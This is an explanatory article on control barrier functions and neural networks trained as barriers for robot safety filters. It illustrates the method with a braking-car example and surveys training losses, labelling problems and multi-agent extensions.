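# Neural control barrier functions: learning them from data and using them as safety filters

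## What a barrier function is and how it corrects an action

A control barrier function is a function that engineers use to keep a machine out of states it must never enter. It assigns every state of the machine a number, which is negative for collisions and other failures and zero or above for states from which the machine can stay safe. The controller limits how fast this number may fall, and the limit shrinks to zero as the number does, so a machine that starts safe stays safe. Engineers have applied the idea to cars, quadrotors, walking robots and teams of robots. Its main use is inside a *safety filter*, a component between a controller and the motors that passes the controller's action if it is safe and otherwise replaces it. A *neural* control barrier function is a neural network trained on data to serve as the barrier. Engineers train these networks because, for most machines, nobody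 knows how to write down a valid barrier.

### States, actions and failures

The *state* $x$ of a system is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, enough of them to predict what happens next. The *action* $u$ (control engineers say "input") is whatever the controller can set at that moment. Take a car driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance $d$ from the wall and its closing speed $s$. Its action is the rate of change of $s$, from $-1$ for full braking to $+1$ for full acceleration:

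$$\dot d = -s, \qquad \dot s = u, \qquad -1 \le u \le 1.$$

The dot means rate of change over time, and the bounds on $u$ are the *input limits*. Most of the theory concerns *dynamics* (rules of motion) of the form

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $f$ is the drift, meaning what the system does at zero action, and $g$ is the effect of the action. For the car, $f = (-s, 0)$ and $g = (0, 1)$. The state can enter through any curved function it likes, but the action enters linearly. (Strictly, the right-hand side is affine in $u$, hence the usual name "control-affine".) Many robot models have this form, and the filter below depends on it.

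The *failure set* contains the states the system must never enter, here $d < 0$. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses this same braking problem to show that some states outside the failure set are also unsafe. A car at speed $s$ travels $s^2/2$ under full braking before it stops. At $d=3$, $s=3$, the car has not hit the wall, but it needs 4.5 units to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. The *maximal safe set* contains only the states from which some sequence of allowed actions avoids failure forever. For an approaching car, that means $d \ge s^2/2$.

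A set is *forward invariant* under a controller if the system, once in the set, never leaves it. If the set also contains no failures, the controller keeps the system safe for all future time from any starting state in the set. Such a set is easy to find, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter*, since a robot that stays parked is safe. But a parked robot is useless, so the hard part is finding a set large enough to work in.

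### The two conditions on a barrier

Let $h$ be a smooth function of the state, and call the states with $h(x) \ge 0$ its *certified set*. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if it meets two conditions.

1. $h(x) < 0$ for every $x$ in the failure set.
2. For every $x$ with $h(x) \ge 0$, some allowed action $u$ satisfies
$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\gamma\, h(x).$$

The second condition is the *decrease condition*. Its left-hand side is $\dot h$, the rate of change of $h$, expanded by the chain rule. Papers often split it into two "Lie derivatives", $L_f h + L_g h\,u$. The constant $\gamma > 0$ is the *gain*. The general theory allows any strictly increasing function $\alpha(h)$ with $\alpha(0)=0$ in place of $\gamma h$, but the linear version is the usual choice. With gain 1, $h$ may decrease at a rate of up to 10 per unit of time where $h = 10$, up to 0.1 where $h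 = 0.1$, and not at all where $h = 0$. Some authors instead define the safe states as those with $h$ at or below zero. Converting their formulas requires flipping the sign of $h$ and the direction of every inequality.

Why do these conditions keep the system safe? Suppose the controller always picks an action that satisfies the decrease condition, and look at $e^{\gamma t} h$. Its rate of change is $e^{\gamma t}(\dot h + \gamma h)$, which is never negative. So $e^{\gamma t}h$ never falls, which gives

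$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

If $h$ starts positive it stays positive, and since every failure has negative $h$, the system never reaches one.

A start exactly on the boundary $h=0$ needs a slightly different argument. There the decrease condition becomes $\dot h \ge 0$, which is enough for invariance by a theorem of Nagumo from the 1940s. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu et al., 2016) uses this theorem to prove the whole result in one line. The theorem also requires that the gradient of $h$ not vanish on the boundary, a condition that the 2016 paper leaves unstated and *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) makes explicit. Where the gradient does vanish, $\dot h$ is zero whatever the system is doing, so every action satisfies the condition. The controller must also vary smoothly enough with the state for the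 equations of motion to have a unique solution.

A certified set contains no failures, and some controller can keep the system inside it, so it cannot be larger than the maximal safe set. Conversely, Ames and colleagues show that if some controller keeps a closed and bounded set invariant, then any smooth $h$ that describes the set and has a nonzero gradient on its edge satisfies the decrease condition on the set for a suitable $\alpha$. Considering only barrier functions therefore loses very little in principle.

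For the car, try

$$h = d - \frac{s^2}{2},$$

the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. If $d<0$ then $h<0$, which settles the first condition. For the second,

$$\dot h = -s - s u = -s(1+u).$$

Full braking, $u=-1$, makes this zero at any speed, so an action that satisfies the decrease condition always exists when $h \ge 0$. With gain 1 and the car approaching, the condition rearranges to

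$$u \le \frac{d - s^2/2}{s} - 1.$$

At $d=3$, $s=2$ the margin $h$ is 1 and the car must brake at half strength or harder, $u \le -0.5$. At $d=2$, $s=2$ the margin is 0 and the car must brake fully.

Ames and colleagues describe a general way to construct such an $h$. They fix an evasive manoeuvre, simulate it from each state, and set $h$ to the lowest safety margin reached along the way. With distance as the margin and full braking as the manoeuvre, this gives $d - s^2/2$ for an approaching car. It gives $d$ for a car already moving away, so $d - s^2/2$ is stricter than necessary for departing cars. The decrease condition still never restricts them, because $-s(1+u)$ cannot be negative when $s$ is negative. If the manoeuvre is the best one available, the method yields the reachability value, which a later section discusses further.

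Definitions differ on whether the decrease condition must also hold outside the certified set. Ames and colleagues impose it there too, which guarantees that the controller brings the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. Hsu and colleagues impose it only inside the set. The braking car's barrier is valid only in this weaker sense, because once $h$ is negative and the car is still approaching the wall, the best any action can do is hold $h$ constant, so no action can bring the car back into the set before it hits the wall.

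Many simulators and learned models move in steps rather than continuously. The *discrete-time* form of the decrease condition, which Agrawal and Sreenath introduced in 2017 for walking robots, compares one step with the next:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

Applying it $k$ times gives $h(x_k) \ge (1-\eta)^k h(x_0) \ge 0$, which is the same argument with powers in place of exponentials. For a step of length $\Delta t$, the continuous condition becomes this one with $\eta = \gamma\,\Delta t$, as long as $\gamma\,\Delta t$ is below 1; Hsu and colleagues use this in their proof, neglecting the integration error within a step. The discrete form needs no derivative of $h$, but $h(x_{k+1})$ is usually not linear in the action. Over one step at constant $u$, the car's $h$ changes by $-(1+u)\,\Delta t\,(s + u\,\Delta t/2)$, which contains a $u^2$ term. Starting from $d=3$,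 $s=2$ with $\Delta t = 0.1$ and $u=-0.5$, $h$ goes from 1 to about 0.901, just above the 0.9 that the discrete condition requires.

### The filter

The *nominal policy* is the controller that does the actual job, such as driving to a destination. It need not be safe. It might be a hand-written planner, a reinforcement-learning policy or a person at the wheel, and the filter treats them all alike. Given the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$, the filter solves

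$$\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\lVert u - u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\gamma h(x), \quad u \text{ within its limits.}$$

This optimization finds the allowed action nearest to the nominal one. The objective is quadratic in $u$, and the barrier constraint is linear in $u$ because the dynamics are linear in the action. This holds even if $h$ is nonlinear, since the constraint uses only the value and gradient of $h$ at the current state. If the input limits are also linear inequalities, the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Ames and colleagues reported in 2016 that controllers built on quadratic programs had run at 200 to 1,000 updates a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale cars.

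If the input limits do not bind, the answer even has a formula. Let $c$ be the shortfall, the amount by which the nominal action misses the constraint (zero if it doesn't). Then

$$u = u_{\text{nom}} + c\,\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert^2}, \qquad a = g(x)^{\!\top}\nabla h(x).$$

The filter moves the action in the direction that raises $h$ fastest, just far enough to satisfy the constraint. Suppose the car is at $d=3$, $s=2$ and its nominal policy outputs full acceleration, $u_{\text{nom}}=1$. Here $a=-2$, and the nominal action would give $\dot h = -4$, below the limit of $-1$. So $c = 3$, and the filter returns $1 - 3/2 = -0.5$. It would leave a nominal action of $-0.8$ unchanged.

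An older and simpler design, the *switching filter*, allows the nominal action unless it would take the system out of the safe set. In that case, the filter hands control to a *fallback policy*, the safest behaviour available. Hsu and colleagues show that with the maximal safe set and the best fallback, this filter is the least restrictive possible, because it overrides only actions after which safety would be lost.

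When the accelerating car starts at $d=3$, $s=2$, the switching filter lets it speed up for another 0.24 time units, until it reaches $d=2.5$ at speed $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, where it has exactly its stopping distance left. The filter then switches instantly from full acceleration to full braking. From the same starting state, the quadratic-program filter brakes at half strength immediately. If the nominal policy keeps commanding full acceleration, the filtered car follows $\dot h = -h$, so its margin decays exponentially as it slowly approaches the wall without reaching it.

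So the quadratic program intervenes earlier and more gently than a switching filter. Hsu and colleagues describe how, when a policy keeps trying to leave the safe set, a switching filter repeatedly overrides and releases it, making the system chatter at the boundary. The gain sets how early the quadratic program intervenes. At $d=3$, $s=2$, a gain of 0.1 already requires $u \le -0.95$, while a gain of 5 gives $u \le 1.5$, which is no restriction at all. As the gain grows, the quadratic program behaves more like a switching filter.

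### Two candidates that fail

A safety filter can never usefully change what the car does if its barrier is just the distance to the wall, $h = d$, which is probably the most obvious choice. This barrier meets the first condition, but its derivative, $\dot h = -s$, does not contain $u$, so the decrease condition becomes $s \le \gamma d$ and depends only on the state. Every action passes when this inequality holds, including full acceleration, and no action can make it hold when it fails.

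This problem is called *high relative degree*. The relative degree of $h$ is the number of times $h$ must be differentiated before the action appears. For the distance it is two, because the action affects the distance only through the speed. The same is true of any constraint on position alone when the controller sets forces or accelerations, which is common in robotics.

The standard repair is to use the quantity that ought to have been non-negative, $\dot d + p\,d = p\,d - s$, as the new $h$. Its derivative does contain $u$. Ames and colleagues present the general version, the *exponential* control barrier function, which repeats this step as many times as the relative degree requires. With $p=1$, the repair gives the candidate $h = d - s$. This rule looks sensible because it keeps the distance at or above one second's worth of travel. The cruise-control demonstration in the same 2019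 paper uses a barrier of this form, the gap to the vehicle ahead minus a fixed headway time multiplied by speed.

The candidate fails for the car with limited brakes. Since $\dot h = -s-u$, the filter with gain 1 requires $u \le d - 2s$. At $d=3$, $s=3$, the candidate is zero, so the state counts as certified. The filter then requires $u \le -3$, but the brakes can only reach $u = -1$. The car needs 4.5 units to stop and has only 3, so even under full braking it hits the wall at a speed of about 1.7.

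The table gives the largest $u$ that each candidate permits at gain 1.

| State | Stopping distance | $h = d - s^2/2$ | $h = d$ | $h = d - s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d=3,\ s=2$ | 2 | $-0.5$ | any action | $-1$ |
| $d=2,\ s=2$ | 2 | $-1$ | any action | $-2$ (impossible) |
| $d=1.5,\ s=1.5$ | 1.125 | $-0.75$ | any action | $-1.5$ (impossible) |
| $d=3,\ s=3$ | 4.5 | not certified | any action | $-3$ (impossible) |

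In the third row, the car can stop with room to spare, yet the quadratic program for $d-s$ has no solution. So the candidate certifies some states from which the car can no longer stop in time, and in some states that are safe it requires harder braking than the car can produce.

Choosing a more cautious $p$ does not help. So, Serlin and colleagues (2023), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, analyse the same system and find that $h = p\,d - s$ is a valid barrier only for $p=0$, which forbids any approach to the wall at all. The reason is geometric. The candidate allows speeds up to $p\,d$, a straight line in distance, while the car can only stop from speeds up to $\sqrt{2d}$, which grows more slowly. The line always overtakes the curve eventually. With $p = 0.1$ that happens at $d=200$ and $s=20$. (A car that could never exceed speed $1/p$ would be fine, and in practice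 a speed limiter is one way out.)

The input limits cause all of this trouble. With unlimited brakes, $d - s$ would be valid, since any action, whether $-3$ or $-300$, would always be available. More generally, So and colleagues call any function that is negative on failures a *candidate*, and point out that if actions have no bounds, nearly every candidate whose derivative contains the action is a barrier, because a large enough action satisfies any linear inequality. With bounds, the designer must check that the required action exists at every certified state. So and colleagues note that this check is hard enough that many papers on control barrier functions leave actuator limits out. In 2016, Ames and colleagues warned that their own construction for high relative degree might fail under input limits, and called design in that case an open question.

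### Where the idea came from

Nagumo's theorem concerned systems with no controller to design. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie revived the idea in 2004 to verify hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches. Their *barrier certificate* is a function whose sign separates the starting states from the unsafe ones, and whose value never moves toward the unsafe side as the system runs. Finding one proves the system safe without simulating any trajectories. But a barrier certificate applies to a system whose controller is already fixed, and gives no way of choosing actions.

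Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer added the choice of action in 2007 and introduced the name "control barrier function". According to Ames and colleagues, Wieland and Allgöwer's condition amounts to requiring that at each state some action gives $\dot h \ge 0$. This is safe but far too strict, because it applies deep inside the safe set as well as at the edge. For the car, the condition is $-s(1+u) \ge 0$, which forces $u=-1$ at any positive closing speed, so a driver moving at walking pace a kilometre from the wall would have to brake as hard as possible.

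Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada loosened the condition in 2014, in a paper on adaptive cruise control that also introduced the quadratic program. Their first barriers were of the type $B = 1/h$, which goes to infinity at the boundary, and they allowed $B$ to grow as long as its growth rate fell toward zero near the boundary. By 2016 Ames and colleagues had added the form that goes to zero at the boundary instead, with the condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$, partly because unbounded values are awkward to handle on embedded computers. The 2019 overview treats this form as standard. Under this condition, $h$ can decrease inside the set but not at the boundary, so a car can drive up to a wall and park.

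### Why hand design gives out

The braking car has two state variables and one obvious best manoeuvre, so its maximal safe set can be written as a formula. The F-16 jet model that So and colleagues test on has sixteen state variables, and nobody can guess its maximal safe set from the equations. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, write that designing barrier functions by hand takes "a good deal of intuition and luck", and this describes experts working on one system at a time.

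The evasive-manoeuvre recipe is more systematic, but someone must supply a good manoeuvre. Unless the lowest margin has a closed form, the filter must also simulate the manoeuvre at every update and compute how the result changes with each state variable. Ames and colleagues warn that this becomes computationally challenging as the dimension grows. The approach is still being developed. In *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Turpin-Aguayo, Freire and Nicotra (2026) call a state safe if a minimum-energy controller can bring it to a safe resting point in a fixed time without breaking a constraint. This handles several state and input limits at once and leaves one number to tune, but it requires linear dynamics. Their test case is a linearised F-16 model with five state variables.

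*Sum-of-squares programming* automates the search for a barrier function when the system's dynamics are polynomials. It uses the fact that a polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative. For the car, $d - h = s^2/2$ is a square, so $h$ never exceeds $d$ and must be negative wherever $d$ is. The method writes both barrier conditions as sum-of-squares conditions with unknown coefficients, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy them. Some of the unknowns multiply each other, so the solver has to alternate between two groups, adjusting one while holding the other fixed, and it may settle on a small certified set. The problem also grows quickly with the number of state variables. To test whether a degree-six polynomial is a sum of squares, the solver fills in a symmetric matrix with one row for each product of variables up to degree three. The matrix has 10 rows for two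 state variables, but 969 rows and about 470,000 unknown entries for sixteen.

Grid methods are not restricted to polynomials. They divide the state space into cells and work backwards in time to compute whether the system can still avoid failure from each cell. This gives the maximal safe set under the input limits, up to numerical error. But a grid with 100 points per variable has ten thousand points for the car, a trillion for a system with six variables and $10^{32}$ for the jet. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables. Three years later, Derajić puts it at roughly five or six, with computation times of seconds to minutes. Derajić adds that each solution holds only for the obstacles present when it was computed.

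According to Dawson and colleagues, researchers began to train neural networks as approximate certificates because sum-of-squares methods are restricted to polynomial dynamics and scale poorly. Networks suit the filter well because, at each update, the quadratic program needs only the value and gradient of $h$ at the current state, which a network can compute in one forward and one backward pass. A network's memory does not have to grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and the network can represent curved shapes that no fixed-degree polynomial would match. Training must find weights for which the two conditions hold, within the input limits, at every certified state.

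## Writing the conditions as a training loss

To train a network as a barrier, engineers turn each condition into a penalty, a number that is zero where the condition holds and grows with the violation. They evaluate the penalties on sampled states, add them up, and adjust the network's weights by gradient descent to shrink the total. The usual penalty is the hinge, $[z]_+ = \max(z,0)$, and the usual loss has three terms:

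$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{failures}} [\,m_f + h(x)\,]_+}_{h \text{ negative on failures}} + w_s\underbrace{\sum_{\text{labelled safe}} [\,m_s - h(x)\,]_+}_{h \text{ positive on safe states}} + w_d\underbrace{\sum_{\text{samples}} [\,m_d - \dot h(x,u) - \gamma h(x)\,]_+}_{\text{decrease condition}}$$

The failure and decrease terms come from the definition of a barrier. We add the safe term because training without it can end in a useless function, as shown below. The weights $w_s$ and $w_d$ set how much each kind of violation counts. For instance, *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) weights the decrease term at 0.2 and the others at 1.

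### What the margins do

If all three margins $m$ were zero, a function equal to zero everywhere would have zero loss. That function does not meet the definition, which requires $h$ to be strictly negative on failures, and a positive $m_f$ rules it out. Margins also leave room for error at states between the samples. *GCBF+* uses a single margin of 0.02 for all three terms. *Adaptive Constraint Sampling for Stochastic Gradient Methods in Constrained Optimization* (Müller, Dimitrieski and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.3 for failures and safe states and 0.1 for the decrease condition. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) uses 1 for failures and safe states, because its planner works in a compressed representation of the robot's state and the gap of 2 between safe and failure values absorbs noise in the decoding.

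These numbers matter mainly relative to the slope of $h$, since multiplying $h$ by ten multiplies every margin it achieves by ten. If a failure state and a labelled-safe state lie a distance $\delta$ apart, $h$ must climb by $m_f + m_s$ over that distance, so large margins and closely spaced labels require a steep $h$.

The decrease margin also shrinks the certified set. At the edge of the braking car's maximal safe set, full braking keeps $h = d - s^2/2$ constant, so this barrier has a positive penalty for any $m_d > 0$. The network has to learn something like $h = d - s^2/1.6$ instead, which is the barrier for a car with 80% of the braking power. At the edge of that smaller set, full braking at speed 2 raises $h$ at a rate of 0.5.

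### Computing the decrease term

The failure and safe terms need only the value of $h$. The decrease term needs its rate of change, which for the car is

$$\dot h = -s\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial d} + u\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}.$$

Automatic differentiation, the procedure that gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, also gives the two partial derivatives of $h$. The dynamics model supplies the factors $-s$ and $u$ that multiply them in $\dot h$. For example, the flawed candidate $h = d - s$ has partial derivatives 1 and $-1$, so at $d=3$, $s=3$, even full braking gives $\dot h = -2$. Since $h = 0$ there, the penalty with gain 1 and $m_d = 0.1$ is 2.1. Gradient descent can lower the penalty by making $h$ fall more steeply with speed, as the true barrier does. It can also lower the penalty by raising $h$, which is wrong because the car cannot stop in time from this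 state.

Some methods avoid the derivative and compare $h$ at successive time steps. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* uses the discrete-time condition directly, and Zhang and colleagues estimate $\dot h$ as the change in $h$ over one step divided by the step length. These methods need only the next state, from a recording or a simulator.

Either way, the penalty requires a choice of action. Müller and colleagues use the action recorded in the data, which is simple but makes the penalty stricter than the definition, which requires only that *some* allowed action work. Suppose the data contain a driver coasting ($u=0$) at $d=2.5$, $s=2$. The true barrier is 0.5 there and may fall at a rate of at most 0.5, but coasting makes it fall at a rate of 2. A valid barrier then gets a penalty of 1.5 because the driver braked late. The section on demonstrations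 covers which recordings are good enough.

Another choice is the action of a policy, often a second network trained alongside the barrier. Dawson and colleagues point out that the barrier penalties can then train the policy without a separate reward. If the loss reaches zero and the policy's actions respect the input limits, then a suitable action exists at every sampled state, because the policy produces one. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) enforces the limits by computing the policy's action as the solution of a small quadratic program over the allowed actions. The network affects only the program's objective, so every output is an allowed action.

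The third choice inserts the best allowed action, which matches the definition exactly. Finding that action usually takes little computation. Since $\dot h$ is linear in $u$, its maximum over a box of actions (or any region with flat sides) lies at a corner. The car's action range has two corners, full braking and full acceleration, so the loss computes $\dot h$ for both and keeps the larger. For a robot with six independently limited actuators, there are 64 corners to check.

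### A function that certifies nothing

The failure term pushes $h$ below zero on every failure state, and the decrease condition limits how quickly $h$ may decrease on certified states, where $h \ge 0$. A function that is negative everywhere therefore satisfies both. For the car, the constant $h=-1$ is negative on every collision and certifies no state, so the decrease condition can't fail anywhere. This constant has zero loss whenever $m_f$ is 1 or less. It is useless in a filter, because its gradient is zero and the quadratic program has no solution anywhere.

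This example assumes that the decrease term covers only states with $h \ge 0$, as the definition allows. Many implementations apply it to all samples. The term then penalizes the constant, but only slightly. With the margins of 0.02 and a gain of 1, $h=-0.02$ adds a loss of 0.04 per sample before weighting. Applying the term to all samples also penalizes the car's true barrier, which meets the condition only inside its certified set.

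So and colleagues give an example that survives the wider penalty. Take a smooth function that peaks at zero at some target state and that suitable actions can raise towards zero faster than the gain requires. Lower it slightly. Now every state is negative, yet the penalties are zero. (Strictly, the condition still fails very close to the peak, where the gradient vanishes, but a finite sample can easily miss so small a region.)

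This happens in practice. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) trained networks on 15 systems, from a pendulum to a quadrotor with 13 state variables, using a related loss built from an equation that the reachability value satisfies. Any constant below the lowest value of the margin function also solves that equation. Ordinary networks trained on the equation alone gave an empty certified set on 14 of the 15 systems.

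They fixed this by adding known safety values at a scattering of states, which they computed by searching over action sequences. They measured the overlap between the learned and true safe sets as the area the two sets share divided by the total area they cover. For the pendulum, with a network that subtracts a learned correction from the margin function, adding these values raised the overlap from 1.5% to 96%. Results were steady as long as the equation term had at most half the weight in the loss. At a weight of 0.7, the certified set was empty in every run. At 0.9, the set contained some states, but all of them led to failure.

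### Labelling safe states

The common fix, which takes less computation than computing values, is to label a set of states safe and have the safe term push $h$ above zero there. The ideal choice is the maximal safe set, but So and colleagues observe that anyone who has computed it by reachability already has a barrier and does not need the network. They found that earlier papers had used the set of starting states, simulated the nominal policy for a fixed time, or assumed a safe set without explaining where it came from.

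If an engineer labels every car that has not yet crashed as safe, the safe states include $d=3$, $s=3$, from which the car hits the wall after 1.27 time units of full braking. Along that path, $h$ must start at $m_s$ or above and end at $-m_f$ or below. The decrease condition would keep $h$ positive the whole way, so $h$ must violate the condition somewhere before the wall, and no valid barrier fits these labels. Training produces a compromise whose certified set is too large, and the weights determine where the violation occurs. The drop in $h$ may fit into a thin strip that contains no samples, in which case the training loss is very low despite the violation.

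Suppose the engineer labels a car safe only if it could stop with half its braking power, $d \ge s^2$. The function $h = d - s^2$ fits these labels and is a valid barrier for an approaching car, but it makes the filter needlessly strict. At $d=5$, $s=2$ with gain 1, the filter requires the car to brake at quarter strength or harder, while the true barrier would let it accelerate at up to half strength. At $d=3$, $s=2$, $h$ does not certify the car, which needs only 2 units to stop. The loss allows a network to certify more states than the labels do, but does not reward it for doing so.

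A popular compromise labels states safe only if they lie at least a fixed distance from failure, and leaves the strip in between unlabelled. Zhang and colleagues explain that this fails under acceleration limits because the width of the strip should depend on the state. The car needs a strip 0.5 wide at speed 1 and 8 wide at speed 4. Zhang and colleagues instead label a state safe if their current policy avoids collisions from it for a set number of simulated steps. The section on rollouts covers this approach.

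*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), which calls learning a candidate "somewhat heuristic", first trains the network to separate safe from unsafe states and then adds the decrease term. It also replaces the hinge with *softplus*, a rounded version that never quite reaches zero, so the loss still has a small gradient after the margin is met. Softplus makes the optimization smoother, but the labels still have to be correct.

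### Training against the worst boundary states

Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, removed the labels altogether. They began with a hand-designed barrier that ignores the input limits and had a network $N$ shrink its certified set. In the sign convention used here,

$$h(x) = h_{\text{hand}}(x) - \big(N(x) - N(x_e)\big)^2,$$

where $x_e$ is a state that the designer knows to be safe, such as a pendulum balanced at rest. The square is never negative, so training can remove states from the original set but cannot add any. At $x_e$ it is zero, so the set can never become empty.

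For the car, the hand-designed part could be $d - 0.1\,s$, and $x_e$ a car parked far from the wall. If the network learns $N = s/\sqrt2$, the result is $h = d - 0.1\,s - s^2/2$. Full braking then raises $h$ at a rate of 0.1 at every speed, so the input limits are no longer a problem. But the required distance is slightly longer, 2.2 units instead of 2 at speed 2.

Training alternates between two steps. First, a search procedure called the critic takes several hundred states on the edge of the certified set and moves them along the edge towards the places where even the best allowed action makes $h$ fall fastest. The network then updates to reduce the violation at the worst of these states. A later section treats such counterexample searches as a route to proof. Training on batches of counterexamples was necessary, because training on one at a time never finished. This fits the paper's explanation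 that repairing one state can break another.

Training can remove violations by shrinking the set, so Liu and colleagues add a term that rewards a larger one. The term sums $\sigma(-h(x))$ over sampled states, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and is steepest at zero. The term therefore has the most effect on states near the edge of the set, where $h(x)$ is close to zero. Raising the term's weight from 0 to 200 made the certified set about 3.3 times larger at a similar training loss.

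They tested the method on a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum, with ten state variables and four inputs. At 99% of sampled boundary states, some allowed action kept the system inside the set, compared with 79% for a hand-designed barrier with tuned parameters. With three different nominal controllers, between 99.0% and 99.6% of simulated runs stayed inside the set. Each run ended just after the system first reached the boundary, so these rates cover only one approach to it. A robot that returns to the boundary a hundred times needs a higher rate. A predictive controller that plans ahead at every step was about as safe, but only from a set 8% as large.

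So and colleagues object to the size term because it is positive for every barrier, including the best possible one. Even at the maximal safe set, the term still pushes the boundary outward, into states from which failure is unavoidable. Its weight therefore trades size against validity, and nobody knows the right weight in advance. They also call the alternating training brittle. Liu and colleagues' own results support some of this criticism. They picked their reported network from five runs for its balance of performance and size, and in one cross-section the predictive controller's safe set extended beyond the learned one. Even so, their method is an advance over labelling by guesswork because it tests the input limits directly.

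### Constraints in place of weights

When the loss is a sum over states, small improvements at many states can outweigh a serious violation at one. This is a problem for a barrier, because a single gap in the boundary may be enough to cause a crash. Constrained training instead requires the function to meet the conditions and minimises something else, such as the size of the weights.

The classical method gives each requirement its own multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$. After each training step the multiplier changes according to

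$$\lambda \leftarrow [\lambda + \eta \cdot \text{violation}]_+,$$

where the violation is negative if the requirement holds with room to spare and $\eta$ is a step size. A requirement that keeps failing gains weight until training deals with it, and one that holds comfortably loses weight. *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (2021) applied this to barriers early on, though it dropped the constraints on how fast $h$ may change, which its theory needs to cover states between the samples. *Position* (2025) argues for the approach in deep learning generally. In one of its experiments no fixed penalty weight landed on a 70% target, while the multiplier method hit it for a broad range of step sizes.

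Multipliers are hard to use when each of millions of sampled states adds its own requirement. Müller and colleagues propose keeping a list of recently violated requirements. Each training step draws from this list half the time and from the full collection otherwise, and a requirement leaves the list after it has held several times in a row. When they trained a barrier for a Dubins car, a standard simplified model of a steered vehicle, the worst violation after ten million steps was three to ten times smaller than with uniform sampling. In their other tests, maintaining the list added less than 10% to the running time.

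However, their barrier is a weighted sum of about 3,400 fixed functions, which makes every requirement linear in the weights, and they leave neural networks to future work. Constraints also don't correct bad labels. If the labelled set is too large and the samples are dense enough to reveal it, the constrained problem has no solution and the multipliers keep growing. That growth is at least visible, whereas a summed loss would hide the problem in an unremarkable average.

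### Smooth networks and built-in guarantees

Image recognition networks usually use the ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)$. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope is constant on each piece and jumps where pieces meet. A safety filter uses the slope at every update, so the ReLU is a poor choice here.

In the car example, errors in the slope of $h$ can make the barrier invalid even when its values are conservative. Suppose a ReLU network replaces $s^2/2$ with straight lines that match it exactly at speeds 0, 1, 2 and 3. The lines never fall below the true curve, so the learned $h$ never underestimates the stopping distance. But the line between speeds 1 and 2 has slope 1.5, so on the edge of the certified set just below speed 2, full braking gives $\dot h \approx -2 + 1.5 = -0.5$, where the condition requires zero or more. At $d=3$, the filter's limit on $u$ would also jump from $-0.67$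 to $-0.4$ as the speed passed 2, while the true limit there is $-0.5$.

Liu and colleagues therefore use tanh units, which are smooth. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* uses ELU units, a smoother variant of the ReLU. In *ORN-CBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025) use sine units, citing earlier evidence that networks built from them accurately reproduce both a function's values and its gradients.

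The output can also have a form that guarantees the first barrier condition. *ORN-CBF* computes

$$h(x) = \text{margin}(x) - r(x), \qquad r(x) \ge 0,$$

where the margin is the distance to the nearest observed obstacle and the network learns only the correction $r$. Since $h$ never exceeds the margin, it is negative inside every observed obstacle however badly training goes, and the failure term becomes unnecessary. For an approaching car the ideal correction is $s^2/2$. A softplus at the output keeps $r$ positive. A ReLU would do so too, but its gradient is zero for negative inputs, which can stall training.

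This form does not enforce the decrease condition, and the certified set is still empty if the correction is large everywhere. In the *ORN-CBF* trials with a ground robot, the version without the form also avoided every collision in ten runs. *VertexCBF* provides stronger evidence that the form helps. For networks trained on known safety values, removing it raised the share of certified states that led to failure on 13 of 15 systems. For a pole balanced on a cart, that share rose from 0.2% to 20%.

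### Barriers for many agents

An ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs, but a drone in a swarm can gain or lose neighbours at any moment. *GCBF+* handles this with a *graph network*. Each agent and each obstacle point that a laser scanner detects becomes a node, with links to the agents that sense it. The network processes each link separately and combines the results in a weighted sum, so it can take any number of neighbours. The weights come from *attention*, a learned estimate of how much each neighbour matters. The network outputs one value of $h$ per agent.

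Zhang and colleagues prove that a valid barrier of this kind covers a swarm of any size, provided a neighbour's influence fades smoothly to zero at the sensing radius. Otherwise $h$ would jump whenever an agent came into range. Their training does not enforce the fading, but the learned weights they plotted approached zero anyway. This is encouraging but is not part of the proof.

*GCBF+* trains a policy network together with the barrier. An earlier version of the method, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023), trained the policy to stay close to the nominal action, which conflicted with the barrier penalties wherever that action was unsafe. *GCBF+* instead trains the policy to stay close to the nominal action as corrected by the quadratic program with the current barrier, so all the loss terms can reach zero together. Each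 robot runs the policy on its local observations, so no central computer has to solve a quadratic program for the whole swarm.

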